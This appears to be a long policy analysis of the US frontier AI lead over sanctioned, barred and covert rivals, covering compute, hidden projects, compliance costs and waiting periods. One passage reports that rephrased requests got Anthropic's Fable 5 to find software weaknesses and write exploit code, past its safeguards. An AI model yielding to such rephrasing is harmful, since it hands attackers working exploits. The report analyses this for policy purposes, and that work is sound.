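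Russia has looked for chips elsewhere without much visible success. Gref visited China in May 2026 to discuss China's most advanced chips, but a person who knew of the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. After Ukrainian drones targeted data centres and supercomputers in Russia, President Putin signed a new decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree.

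Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate, since its president has told Putin that Sber and Yandex are welcome there. Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh financial group, has said it is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At the usual eight chips a server, that is up to 2,400 B300s, or about 8,200 H100e. Renting more than about 220 of the chips to Russian companies would bring the data centre under the US rule of November 2026. Freedom Holding has announced no plan to rent to them, and its head, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business links with Russia.

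Russian businesses have turned to Chinese models, which are cheap and can run on computers inside Russia (The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges*, 2026). A Russian company that wants the strongest model it can run there will probably do better with K3 than with Sber's GigaChat 4. GigaChat 4 gives the state a model that handles Russian well, from a supplier the state controls.

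### Iran and North Korea

Iran's published models are much smaller and mostly start from foreign weights. For PersianMind, published in 2024, University of Tehran researchers added 10,000 Persian tokens to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 and further trained it on nearly 2 billion tokens of Persian text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 7,000 times as many. Projects like PersianMind make a foreign model useful in Persian but don't show how well Iran could train its own.

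| State | Best-known domestic models | Do they start from foreign weights? | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | GigaChat 4 (708 billion parameters) | Sber says not, though the design borrows from DeepSeek; YandexGPT 5 Pro did | Older Nvidia chips; total confidential |
| Iran | Small Persian models, such as PersianMind | Mostly yes | No reliable public figure |
| North Korea | None that outsiders can test | Not known | No reliable public figure |

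In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The sum is close to the $7.4 billion that DeepSeek raised in June and about 29 times what Z.ai spent on research compute in a year. A state can evidently get the budget of a leading Chinese laboratory without investors.

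Suppose North Korea could spend all $6.3 billion on compute in one year at ordinary prices. Anthropic's commitments for the next twelve months are 11 times as large, so the implied lag is 11 months. But no cloud company can lawfully rent to North Korea on that scale, and Nvidia won't sell to it. On the Chinese black market, the same money would buy about 270,000 H100e at 2025 prices, which is two-fifths of all the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in two years. A buyer who got only 2,000 chips, the size of a large black-market order, would trail Anthropic by about 31 months. The 20-month difference is a fair measure of how much supplier approval helps a developer with this much money.

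These figures overstate what North Korea could do. It first has to turn stolen cryptocurrency into something a chip dealer will accept, and it needs people who have trained large models. It can order its own scientists to work on a project, but it can't recruit from OpenAI, as Tencent did. The money would buy much more if North Korea spent it on running copies of K3, but there too it would run out of chips to buy long before it ran out of money.

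### The Soviet biological weapons programme

None of these states has had to hide its AI work from its own public or from inspectors. The Soviet Union did hide a weapons programme and had no trouble paying for it.

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 it joined Britain and the Soviet Union in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that was officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in *Biohazard* (1999). He put Biopreparat's staff at more than 30,000.

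Other governments had suspicions, particularly after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. They did not get a detailed inside account until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

A covert project run by a state can be large. The illegal bookmakers Reuter studied stayed small because every employee could inform on them. Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, had about six times as many staff as Anthropic has now, and it kept most of its work secret for more than 15 years. The Soviet state paid people well, controlled where they could travel and ran the courts, so defecting was difficult and dangerous.

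Soviet scientists were not especially well placed to build a leading biological weapons programme. The state had suppressed genetics until the mid-1960s, and Western laboratories were ahead in the new techniques of molecular biology. The Soviet programme would probably have trailed in an open race, but it became the largest in the world because its main rivals had stopped theirs. Secrecy still slowed the scientists down, but this mattered little without active competitors.

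The comparison is weaker on supply. The Soviet Union could make or buy nearly everything it needed, and no small group of foreign companies controlled an essential input. Frontier AI depends on chips from a few factories, so other governments can do more to hold back a covert AI project.

### A hidden project and a moving frontier

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) concluded that inspectors enforcing an international AI agreement could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. That is only 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the world's AI compute, but far more than any known black-market order. A leading laboratory with 2 million H100e would have 20 to 200 times as much compute.

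| Hidden compute | Lag if effective compute grows 12-fold a year | Lag at 15-fold | Lag at 300-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 26 months | 23 months | 11 months |
| 100,000 H100e | 14 months | 13 months | 6 months |

The last column uses MIRI's estimate that followers' algorithms improve 60-fold a year, a rate that depends on having leaders to copy. The other two columns assume that the hidden project learns of each improvement as soon as the leaders do, which is optimistic for a group that can't hire openly or publish.

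However, a hidden project has no customers to serve, whereas Anthropic spent only about 60 per cent of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Counting only that share cuts the ratios to 120 and 12, and the lag at 15-fold annual growth to 21 or 11 months.

As long as licensed developers keep improving their models, a hidden project of this size stays one to two years behind. Open-weight models are 4 to 10 months behind, so one of them would serve the project better than any model it could train.

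### A hidden project and a ceiling

An agreement such as the one MIRI proposes would stop the leading developers from training better models, though they could go on serving their existing ones. The lag of a sanctioned state or covert project would then be the time it needs to catch up.

Suppose the leaders stop with effective compute E, and the hidden project has E / R. It can't get more chips, so only its algorithms improve, by a factor of a each year. It catches up after T years, when

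E × aᵀ / R = E, so aᵀ = R, and therefore T = ln R / ln a.

In the open market, algorithms improve about threefold a year. Under an agreement, progress would slow because most researchers would stop. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses informally that a ban would cut total frontier research effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level. The table assumes that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, slows in proportion to the fall in effort.

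| Pace of the hidden project's algorithms | Time to catch up with 100,000 H100e | Time to catch up with 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before the agreement (3× a year) | 2.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Half as fast (1.7× a year) | 5.5 years | 9.6 years |
| A tenth as fast (1.12× a year) | 27 years | 48 years |

The outcome depends mostly on the pace of research, which outsiders know less about than any other input. Scher cites a finding that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, so a lack of chips would not stop that part of the work. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and the value of several of the most important innovations depends on scale. Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research in future. A shortage of people would have less effect on a covert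 project that could use a capable open-weight model to do research.

Open weights also give the hidden project a better starting point. If the best open model is 4 to 10 months behind when the leaders stop, the project has only that gap to close. If algorithms improve threefold a year, and effective compute grew 15-fold a year before the stop, each month of lag takes about two and a half months to close (ln 15 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5). The project would then catch up in 10 to 25 months instead of three to five years. A facility with 10,000 H100e is big enough for this, since it could repeat K3's final training run, at the size assumed earlier, in about two months.

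The level at which an agreement caps training compute also matters. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposed agreements. At 35 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²³ FLOP a day.

| Proposal (all 2025) | Ceiling (FLOP) | Time for 10,000 H100e to reach it | Time for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 3 days | 8 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 33 days | 3 days |
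| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 9 years | 11 months |

If the agreement capped training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the largest run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 tally, a hidden project would struggle to exceed the cap, and licensed developers could keep improving for a while. This would preserve their lead, but also most of the risk that the agreement was meant to prevent. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, licensed developers would stop advancing, and a hidden facility could exceed the cap within days. Surpassing the leaders' existing models would be much harder, because they took hundreds of times as much compute. But the lower the cap, the more the agreement relies on finding every facility.

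However, licensed developers would keep their chips. If the hidden project were discovered after three years, they would still have 20 to 200 times its compute and could overtake it with a few months of training, if their governments allowed it. A ceiling suspends the advantage of legitimacy, which returns only if someone discovers the hidden project in time.

### MIRI's reply

MIRI's team accepts much of this. It writes that when only some countries join, the most cautious developers slow down while reckless ones race ahead. It also concedes that outsiders' better algorithms could in time cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, though it thinks a "compute-poor rogue state" would need many years to get there. The table above supports that estimate if research slows a lot, but not if research starts from a good open model and continues at the old pace.

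The team would mainly deny outsiders chips, using the coalition's control of the supply chain. Members would also move their own chips into monitored sites so that outsiders could not rent them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to searching for secret data centres. They also consider a simpler alternative, in which the United States keeps its lead through strong export controls and tight security around model weights. They say it could then regulate frontier AI at home without a treaty, "at least in the short term".

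Denying new chips doesn't remove the unrecorded chips that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that China has 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips, more than six times the amount in the largest hidden facility in these calculations. China's government is better placed than anyone to find them, which is one reason the proposal needs China as a founding member. The catch-up times above don't account for wear on hidden chips, so they are somewhat too short.

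The second part of the reply is detection, mostly through people. Members would share intelligence and could demand an inspection within 24 hours of a credible concern. The agreement would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Scher suggests also paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Its programme passes on 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Soviet case suggests that relying on insiders is right, because one provided what years of suspicion had not, but also that detection could take a long time. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI, so there are fewer people to watch than in the Soviet programme's field of biology.

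The agreement would bar its members' citizens from funding, teaching or working for a banned project anywhere in the world. Former AI developers would be offered paid positions in safer research, so a rogue state would have to pay more to hire them.

The team's third answer is to make joining worth more than staying out. Members would get supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful applications, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring. Outsiders would be barred from selling AI services to members and would face limits on the raw materials for chips. These incentives should work best on states that trade heavily with the United States or China. They would have little effect on a state already under sanctions or one that has signed the agreement and is cheating.

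MIRI's team offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments deal with states that seek dangerous technology. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and severe sanctions made it poorer without stopping it. Sabotage repeatedly set back Iran's programme, but only because other governments knew where to aim it.

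## What compliance costs

A licensed developer operates openly, unlike a hidden project, which has to avoid being found. Governments can make the licensed developer document and test its models, delay a release or take a product off the market, and anyone with a grievance can sue it. Most of these burdens are small compared with a lead of four to nine months over Chinese developers. The larger ones depend on decisions that governments and courts haven't made yet.

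### Paperwork and testing

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document them, and anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must also evaluate it for serious risks and report serious incidents. The best-known official cost estimate covers the act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, rather than its rules for general-purpose models. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for an outside check.

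That comes to between 4 and 9 per cent of the system's price. A frontier developer probably pays a much smaller share, because assessing a model that cost ten times as much doesn't take ten times the work. Even if compliance used up 4 to 9 per cent of its compute budget, the developer would fall behind by 5 to 13 days, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year.

US state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. At its November revenue rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about seven minutes. The EU can fine a developer that breaks its rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which would be about $2.4 billion for Anthropic at the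 same rate.

The other way to estimate the cost of the paperwork is to count the staff it would need. Two hundred people working only on compliance would cost Anthropic about $240 million a year at its average cost per employee. That is a third of 1 per cent of the $70 billion it has committed to spend over the next twelve months, and is equivalent to about half a day of lag.

Testing and safeguards cost more than documentation, and Anthropic took on much of that work voluntarily. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Customers disliked two other measures. Anthropic kept their data for 30 days to look for misuse, and it set its filters to block many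 harmless requests as a safety margin.

Anthropic supported the state laws, but argues in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that publishing safety practices is no longer enough. On 10 June 2026 it asked Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Small firms would be exempt, so the fixed costs would fall on companies that can easily pay them. On 12 June the government blocked Anthropic's own models, though no such law was in place.

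### The order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found that rephrasing a request could get Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. After the government learned of their report, it sent Anthropic an order under export control law on 12 June. The order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own employees, from both models (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched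 both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department probably used its power to privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never issued one this broad, and this one restricted a fully licensed developer as effectively as earlier letters had restricted barred ones.

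Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It tested the same requests on other models, and every one it tried could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't cover. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon paper, wrote that the technique was something defenders need, not a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards (Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). David Sacks, quoted by Asianet Newsable, said instead that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

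On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days. In return Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, dedicated staff and a share of its compute for testing. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter interrupts harmless coding work more often, so customers got back a slightly less useful model.

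### Voluntary access before release

The order came ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary system. His executive order of 2 June asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. It stated that it created no licensing requirement, and Just Security notes that the president couldn't have created one without authority from Congress.

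OpenAI was the next company to accept nominally voluntary limits. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default. The general release followed in July.

A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in Washington, predicted that the executive order would work as compulsory preapproval and later considered the prediction confirmed. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Secrecy adds to the burden of compliance, because a developer can't plan a launch around conditions it hasn't seen.

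If the government used all 30 days for each new model, customers would get every model up to a month late. The American lead in released models would look a month shorter, though the developer's real capability would not change. Chinese laboratories would also have to wait a month longer to distil each model.

### Lost sales and lost research

The June order stopped Anthropic's sales of two models. At worst, it could have stopped all of Anthropic's sales for 19 days. Anthropic took in $4.8 billion in the first quarter and projected $10.9 billion for the second, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Its IPO filing lists $16.3 billion for the half-year, which implies about $11.5 billion for the second quarter, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. Losing that much from the $70 billion in commitments would delay Anthropic by four or five days.

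The real loss must have been much smaller, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also seems to have beaten its own projection for the quarter. The forecasting company FutureSearch put its pessimistic case for Anthropic's valuation at about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion after it, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Five months later Anthropic sold shares worth $81 billion.

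Research could continue on the company's own computers, but foreign employees, whom frontier laboratories employ in large numbers, lost access to the new models. The testing organisation METR found in November that AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If the whole company had lost all AI help for the 19 days, it would have lost a little over nine days of progress. Only some staff lost access, and only to the newest models, so the actual loss was probably a day or two.

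A longer or wider order would do far more damage. If the government had blocked all of Anthropic's models for the third quarter, the company would have lost up to $17 billion in sales, about a quarter of the $70 billion and equivalent to a little more than a month of lag. Lenders and cloud companies might then have reconsidered the long contracts that Anthropic's revenue supports. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and customers (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)).

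The order may also have changed how developers and customers behave. Fortune (2026) suggests that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release and that foreign customers might turn to home-grown models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that labs might keep more models in-house and tell the government less about weaknesses. A developer that kept more models in-house would lose sales but not capability.

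### Lawsuits

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement reduced its lead by less than a month. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sought a much more severe remedy when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

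Only a visible company risks a court-ordered halt, because plaintiffs need a defendant they can name and a court that can enforce its orders. Moonshot and DeepSeek could carry on if the non-profits won, and a covert developer would not be in the case. Each month of a complete halt would take a month off the American lead, so a halt of four to nine months would end it. Such a halt looks unlikely, because the plaintiffs are trying to use one state's consumer law to stop an entire industry.

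Following safety rules may not protect a developer from such suits either. Amodei himself argues that AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have obeyed every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### A wait before new models improve their successors

The most burdensome rule under discussion is a waiting period that Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). AI models already do much of the work of building the next models, and many researchers fear that this loop, called recursive self-improvement, could run too fast for people to understand or control. Amodei rejects a pause but would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could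 lengthen the wait.

| Activity during the wait | Would Amodei's rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| Using the new model to write code or run experiments for the next one | Yes |
| Doing the same research with older models | No |
| Testing the new model and using it for safety research | No |
| Selling the new model to customers | No |

A stricter version, proposed in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), would let a developer use a model internally only for safety testing until a set number of days after registering it with an auditor. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime.

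A 90-day wait to use a new model delays a developer by much less than 90 days, because older models stay available. Suppose the new model makes research 25% faster than the previous one did. In 90 days without it, the developer does work that would have taken 72 days with the new model, a loss of 18 days. With two such models a year, the developer's lead would shrink by about five weeks a year.

The loss is larger if AI soon does most AI research, because each delayed model delays the next one too. Two estimates assume this and use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence (ASI), and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay to two earlier milestones.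 Subtracting these delays from the American lead gives the following.

| Wait and milestone | Delay | Left of a 4-month lead | Left of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 1.2 months | 2.8 months | 7.8 months |
| 60 to 90 days, AI that matches the best AI researchers (Lifland) | About 2 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| 60 to 90 days, AI that can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | 3.5 to 5 months | 0 to 0.5 months | 4 to 5.5 months |
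| 60 days, superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 4.1 months | None | 4.9 months |

A wait of this length could therefore use up all of a short lead, or about half of a long one. The two estimates share a model, so their agreement is little extra evidence, and Lifland stresses that his figures come from wide distributions. Subtracting the wait from the lead also overstates the loss, because Chinese developers learn from American models and slower American progress would slow them a little too.

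Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland's model estimates that the six-week delay set Anthropic back only two or three days because research continued, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Some of those fixes may protect the lead, since a rival that steals a model needs no chips to train it.

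Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei recommends for everyone, partly because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the laboratories' staff want the government to verify that everybody slows down together. A US law would solve this problem among American companies, whose relative positions would hardly change, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

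Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and can slow China in other ways, such as by tightening chip controls. Lifland supports the wait and wants it to be longer, but doubts that a lead of months is enough. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

### Do safety rules help less careful rivals?

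Opponents of regulation argue that any delay helps whoever ignores the rules. RANE, a risk analysis company, wrote that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory". *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes a warning in Anthropic's filing that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated places move faster. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, argues that licensing protects large companies from new ones. That last cost falls on small developers that follow the rules and would, if anything, strengthen the leaders.

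In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, replies that the argument depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a burst of speed produces a lasting advantage, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than careless development destroys.

Abiri cites a public leaderboard on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The second figure dates from just after DeepSeek's R1 had briefly narrowed the gap. Abiri is right that Chinese developers copy each advance within months, but American laboratories have kept producing new ones, so their lead has lasted for years.

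Abiri's evidence that rules can speed companies up comes mostly from other industries. British financial firms that joined a regulator's testing scheme were authorised 40 per cent faster and later received more investment. But stronger firms may have been more likely to join, and none of them was in a race with a foreign rival where a few months mattered. Abiri accepts that bad rules are expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 cost American banks more than $50 billion a year. For AI, he relies partly on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, bankruptcy and immigration rules, and rigid labour markets. Mistral fits this explanation, since it has both kinds of approval and still trails DeepSeek.

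Abiri is most persuasive about the rivals. China has required security assessments of public AI services since 2023, and Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited about six months for its approval. Later models passed within weeks, once developers knew what documents to submit. A barred developer therefore has compliance costs too, though its government can reduce them whenever it wants to catch up.

| Kind of developer | Time lost under the 2026 rules | Extra loss from a US wait of 60 to 90 days |
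|---|---|---|
| Fully licensed, American | Under a month, on generous assumptions | About 1 to 5 months |
| Barred | Weeks for registration at home | None directly |
| In a sanctioned state | Probably little, as the state usually backs the project | None |
| Covert | None until someone finds it | None |

Abiri's third point is that a short lead isn't worth much, because rivals soon have the same dangerous capabilities and both sides are then less safe. That is a good reason not to give up safety rules to gain a few months. It helps less if a plan depends on compliant developers staying ahead, because a shorter delay is enough to erase a shorter lead. Abiri praises the US drug regulator for cutting its median review of new medicines from 26.6 months to 9.9, but a ten-month review of each new AI model before its developer could use it would last longer than the American lead.

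## When the advantage shrinks and when it grows

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, because chips do more arithmetic per dollar and better algorithms need less of it. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) distinguish two effects of this trend. More developers can afford to reach any given level of capability (the access effect), and every developer gets a more capable model from the same budget (the performance effect). Because the performance effect also benefits the largest investors, they keep advancing while their earlier capabilities spread to other developers.

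### A lead and a threshold

Suppose a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, appears in any model that costs at least $1 billion to train at today's prices. A leader can spend $1 billion on a model, a second developer $100 million and a small group $1 million. Each year hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, the rates Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. Together these gains cut the cost of training a given model by about three quarters each year.

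The second developer needs the cost to fall tenfold. If the cost falls fourfold each year, that takes ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.66 years, or 20 months. The small group needs a thousandfold fall, which takes about five years.

If its budget never changed, the leader would stay 20 months ahead permanently. But the biggest investors have raised their budgets faster than anyone else and kept some of their algorithms secret, and Pilz and colleagues expect both practices to widen the gap. Gundlach and colleagues assume that leading budgets grow 3.57-fold a year, in which case the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year while the second developer's grows only fourfold.

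| Time from now | Cost of the dangerous ability | Second developer's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $1 billion | 10 months |
| 1 year | $250 million | 16 months |
| 2 years | $62 million | 22 months |
| 5 years | $1 million | 39 months |

The lag starts at 10 months rather than 20 because the leader's budget was smaller in the past. After two years the lag has doubled to 20 months, but the second developer has already had the dangerous ability for four months. That would satisfy a policy that requires careful developers to have the best models, but not one that requires keeping the ability from careless developers.

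The 20-month figure is also too high, because the example assumes developers use only models they trained themselves. Anyone can download an open-weight model that trails the leaders by 4 to 10 months.

A lead still gives the leader time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest developers could use their better models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this works where attack is easier than defence. For example, even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

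The performance effect also ends when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys a useful advantage on that task, and smaller developers catch up. An international cap on training runs would deliberately create such a ceiling, so a hidden project could catch up with developers who obeyed the cap.

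### Diminishing returns

Gundlach and colleagues argue that leads shrink even without a ceiling. They measure a model by its loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next word, and use a formula that other researchers fitted to earlier training runs:

loss = 1070 × C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7,

where C is training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute removes the 1.7, so only the first term can improve. With 10²⁵ FLOP the loss is 1.84, and with ten times as much it is 1.80. The next tenfold increase takes it to 1.77. Each step costs ten times as much as the last and improves the score by less.

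In one comparison, a leader's budget grows 3.57-fold a year while a "meek" developer always spends $1,000. The gap between their models' losses widens at first and peaks after a little over three years. After that, the leader's extra money matters less because both developers are close to the lowest achievable loss. With an older estimate of how fast returns diminish, the gap peaks after about ten years.

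This is consistent with the table above. In the same calculation, the meek developer falls further behind every year, measured by how long ago the leader passed its current level. But Gundlach and colleagues claim that each month of lead is worth less. That would help outsiders and hurt anyone who relies on compliant developers having clearly better models.

Recent progress so far gives little support to the claim that extra compute adds almost nothing to capabilities. If that were true, the gap between American and Chinese models should have vanished on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but the leading American model was about nine points ahead of DeepSeek's V3.2 in December 2025 and about ten points ahead of Kimi K3 in September 2026. A newer Chinese model may have been closer by then.

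Gundlach and colleagues call their own data inconclusive. They found that cheap models, at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens, were catching up with the best models on a public knowledge test. But when they compared models of a fixed size, as a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

The formula assumes that models learn by predicting a fixed body of human text, which can teach only a limited number of skills. This assumption is outdated, because leading developers now also train models with reinforcement learning on tasks they have built, and on text that other models wrote. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument holds for these methods.

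Small differences in accuracy also matter more in long tasks. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right finishes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time, while one that gets 98 per cent right finishes it 13 per cent of the time. Gundlach and colleagues likewise calculate that the leader's advantage lasts longer as the number of steps rises. Convergence therefore seems most likely on short questions, where Chinese models already match American ones on several public tests, and least likely on long agentic tasks, where K3 fell well short of the American models.

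### How much stricter controls would add

If compute still matters, the lead depends partly on how strictly the United States enforces its controls. On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group published two scenarios for the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms.

In the strict scenario, Washington enforces its limits on renting chips abroad, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200. The ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it reaches 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or falls to 5 if production grows fast. In the transactional scenario, the Trump administration makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 by 2030, again depending on Chinese production.

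The lag formula, L = ln R / ln g, converts these ratios to months. The last column assumes that compute grows only as fast as chip sales.

| Scenario | Ratio (R) | Lag if effective compute grows 15-fold a year | Lag at 7.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, before strict enforcement | 6 | 8 months | 11 months |
| 2027, strict | 12 | 11 months | 15 months |
| 2027, transactional | 7 | 9 months | 12 months |
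| 2030, strict, slow Chinese production | 17 | 13 months | 17 months |
| 2030, strict, fast Chinese production | 5 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 2030, transactional, slow Chinese production | 5 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 2030, transactional, fast Chinese production | 3 | 5 months | 7 months |

These changes are small given how much the policies differ. Doubling the compute gap in 2027 adds three or four months to the lag, and a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before using new models for research might offset that gain. At the faster growth rate, the full range of 2030 outcomes, from a ratio of 3 to a ratio of 17, spans less than eight months. Under strict enforcement, Chinese chip production changes the lag by more than five months by 2030, more than the 2027 policy choice does.

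National ratios also don't show how each country divides its chips among developers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written in 2025, put American compute at five times China's but the American lead at only three to six months. It predicted that a single Chinese project would gather 10 per cent of world compute, out of China's 15, while the leading American company held 15 to 20 per cent. In early 2026 Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still competing for China's chips. Pooling those chips would have a larger effect than strict enforcement. At Rhodium's ratio of 12, if the American leader has a fifth of its country's compute and the Chinese project has two-thirds of China's, the ratio between the two developers is 3.6 and the lag drops from 11 months to under six.

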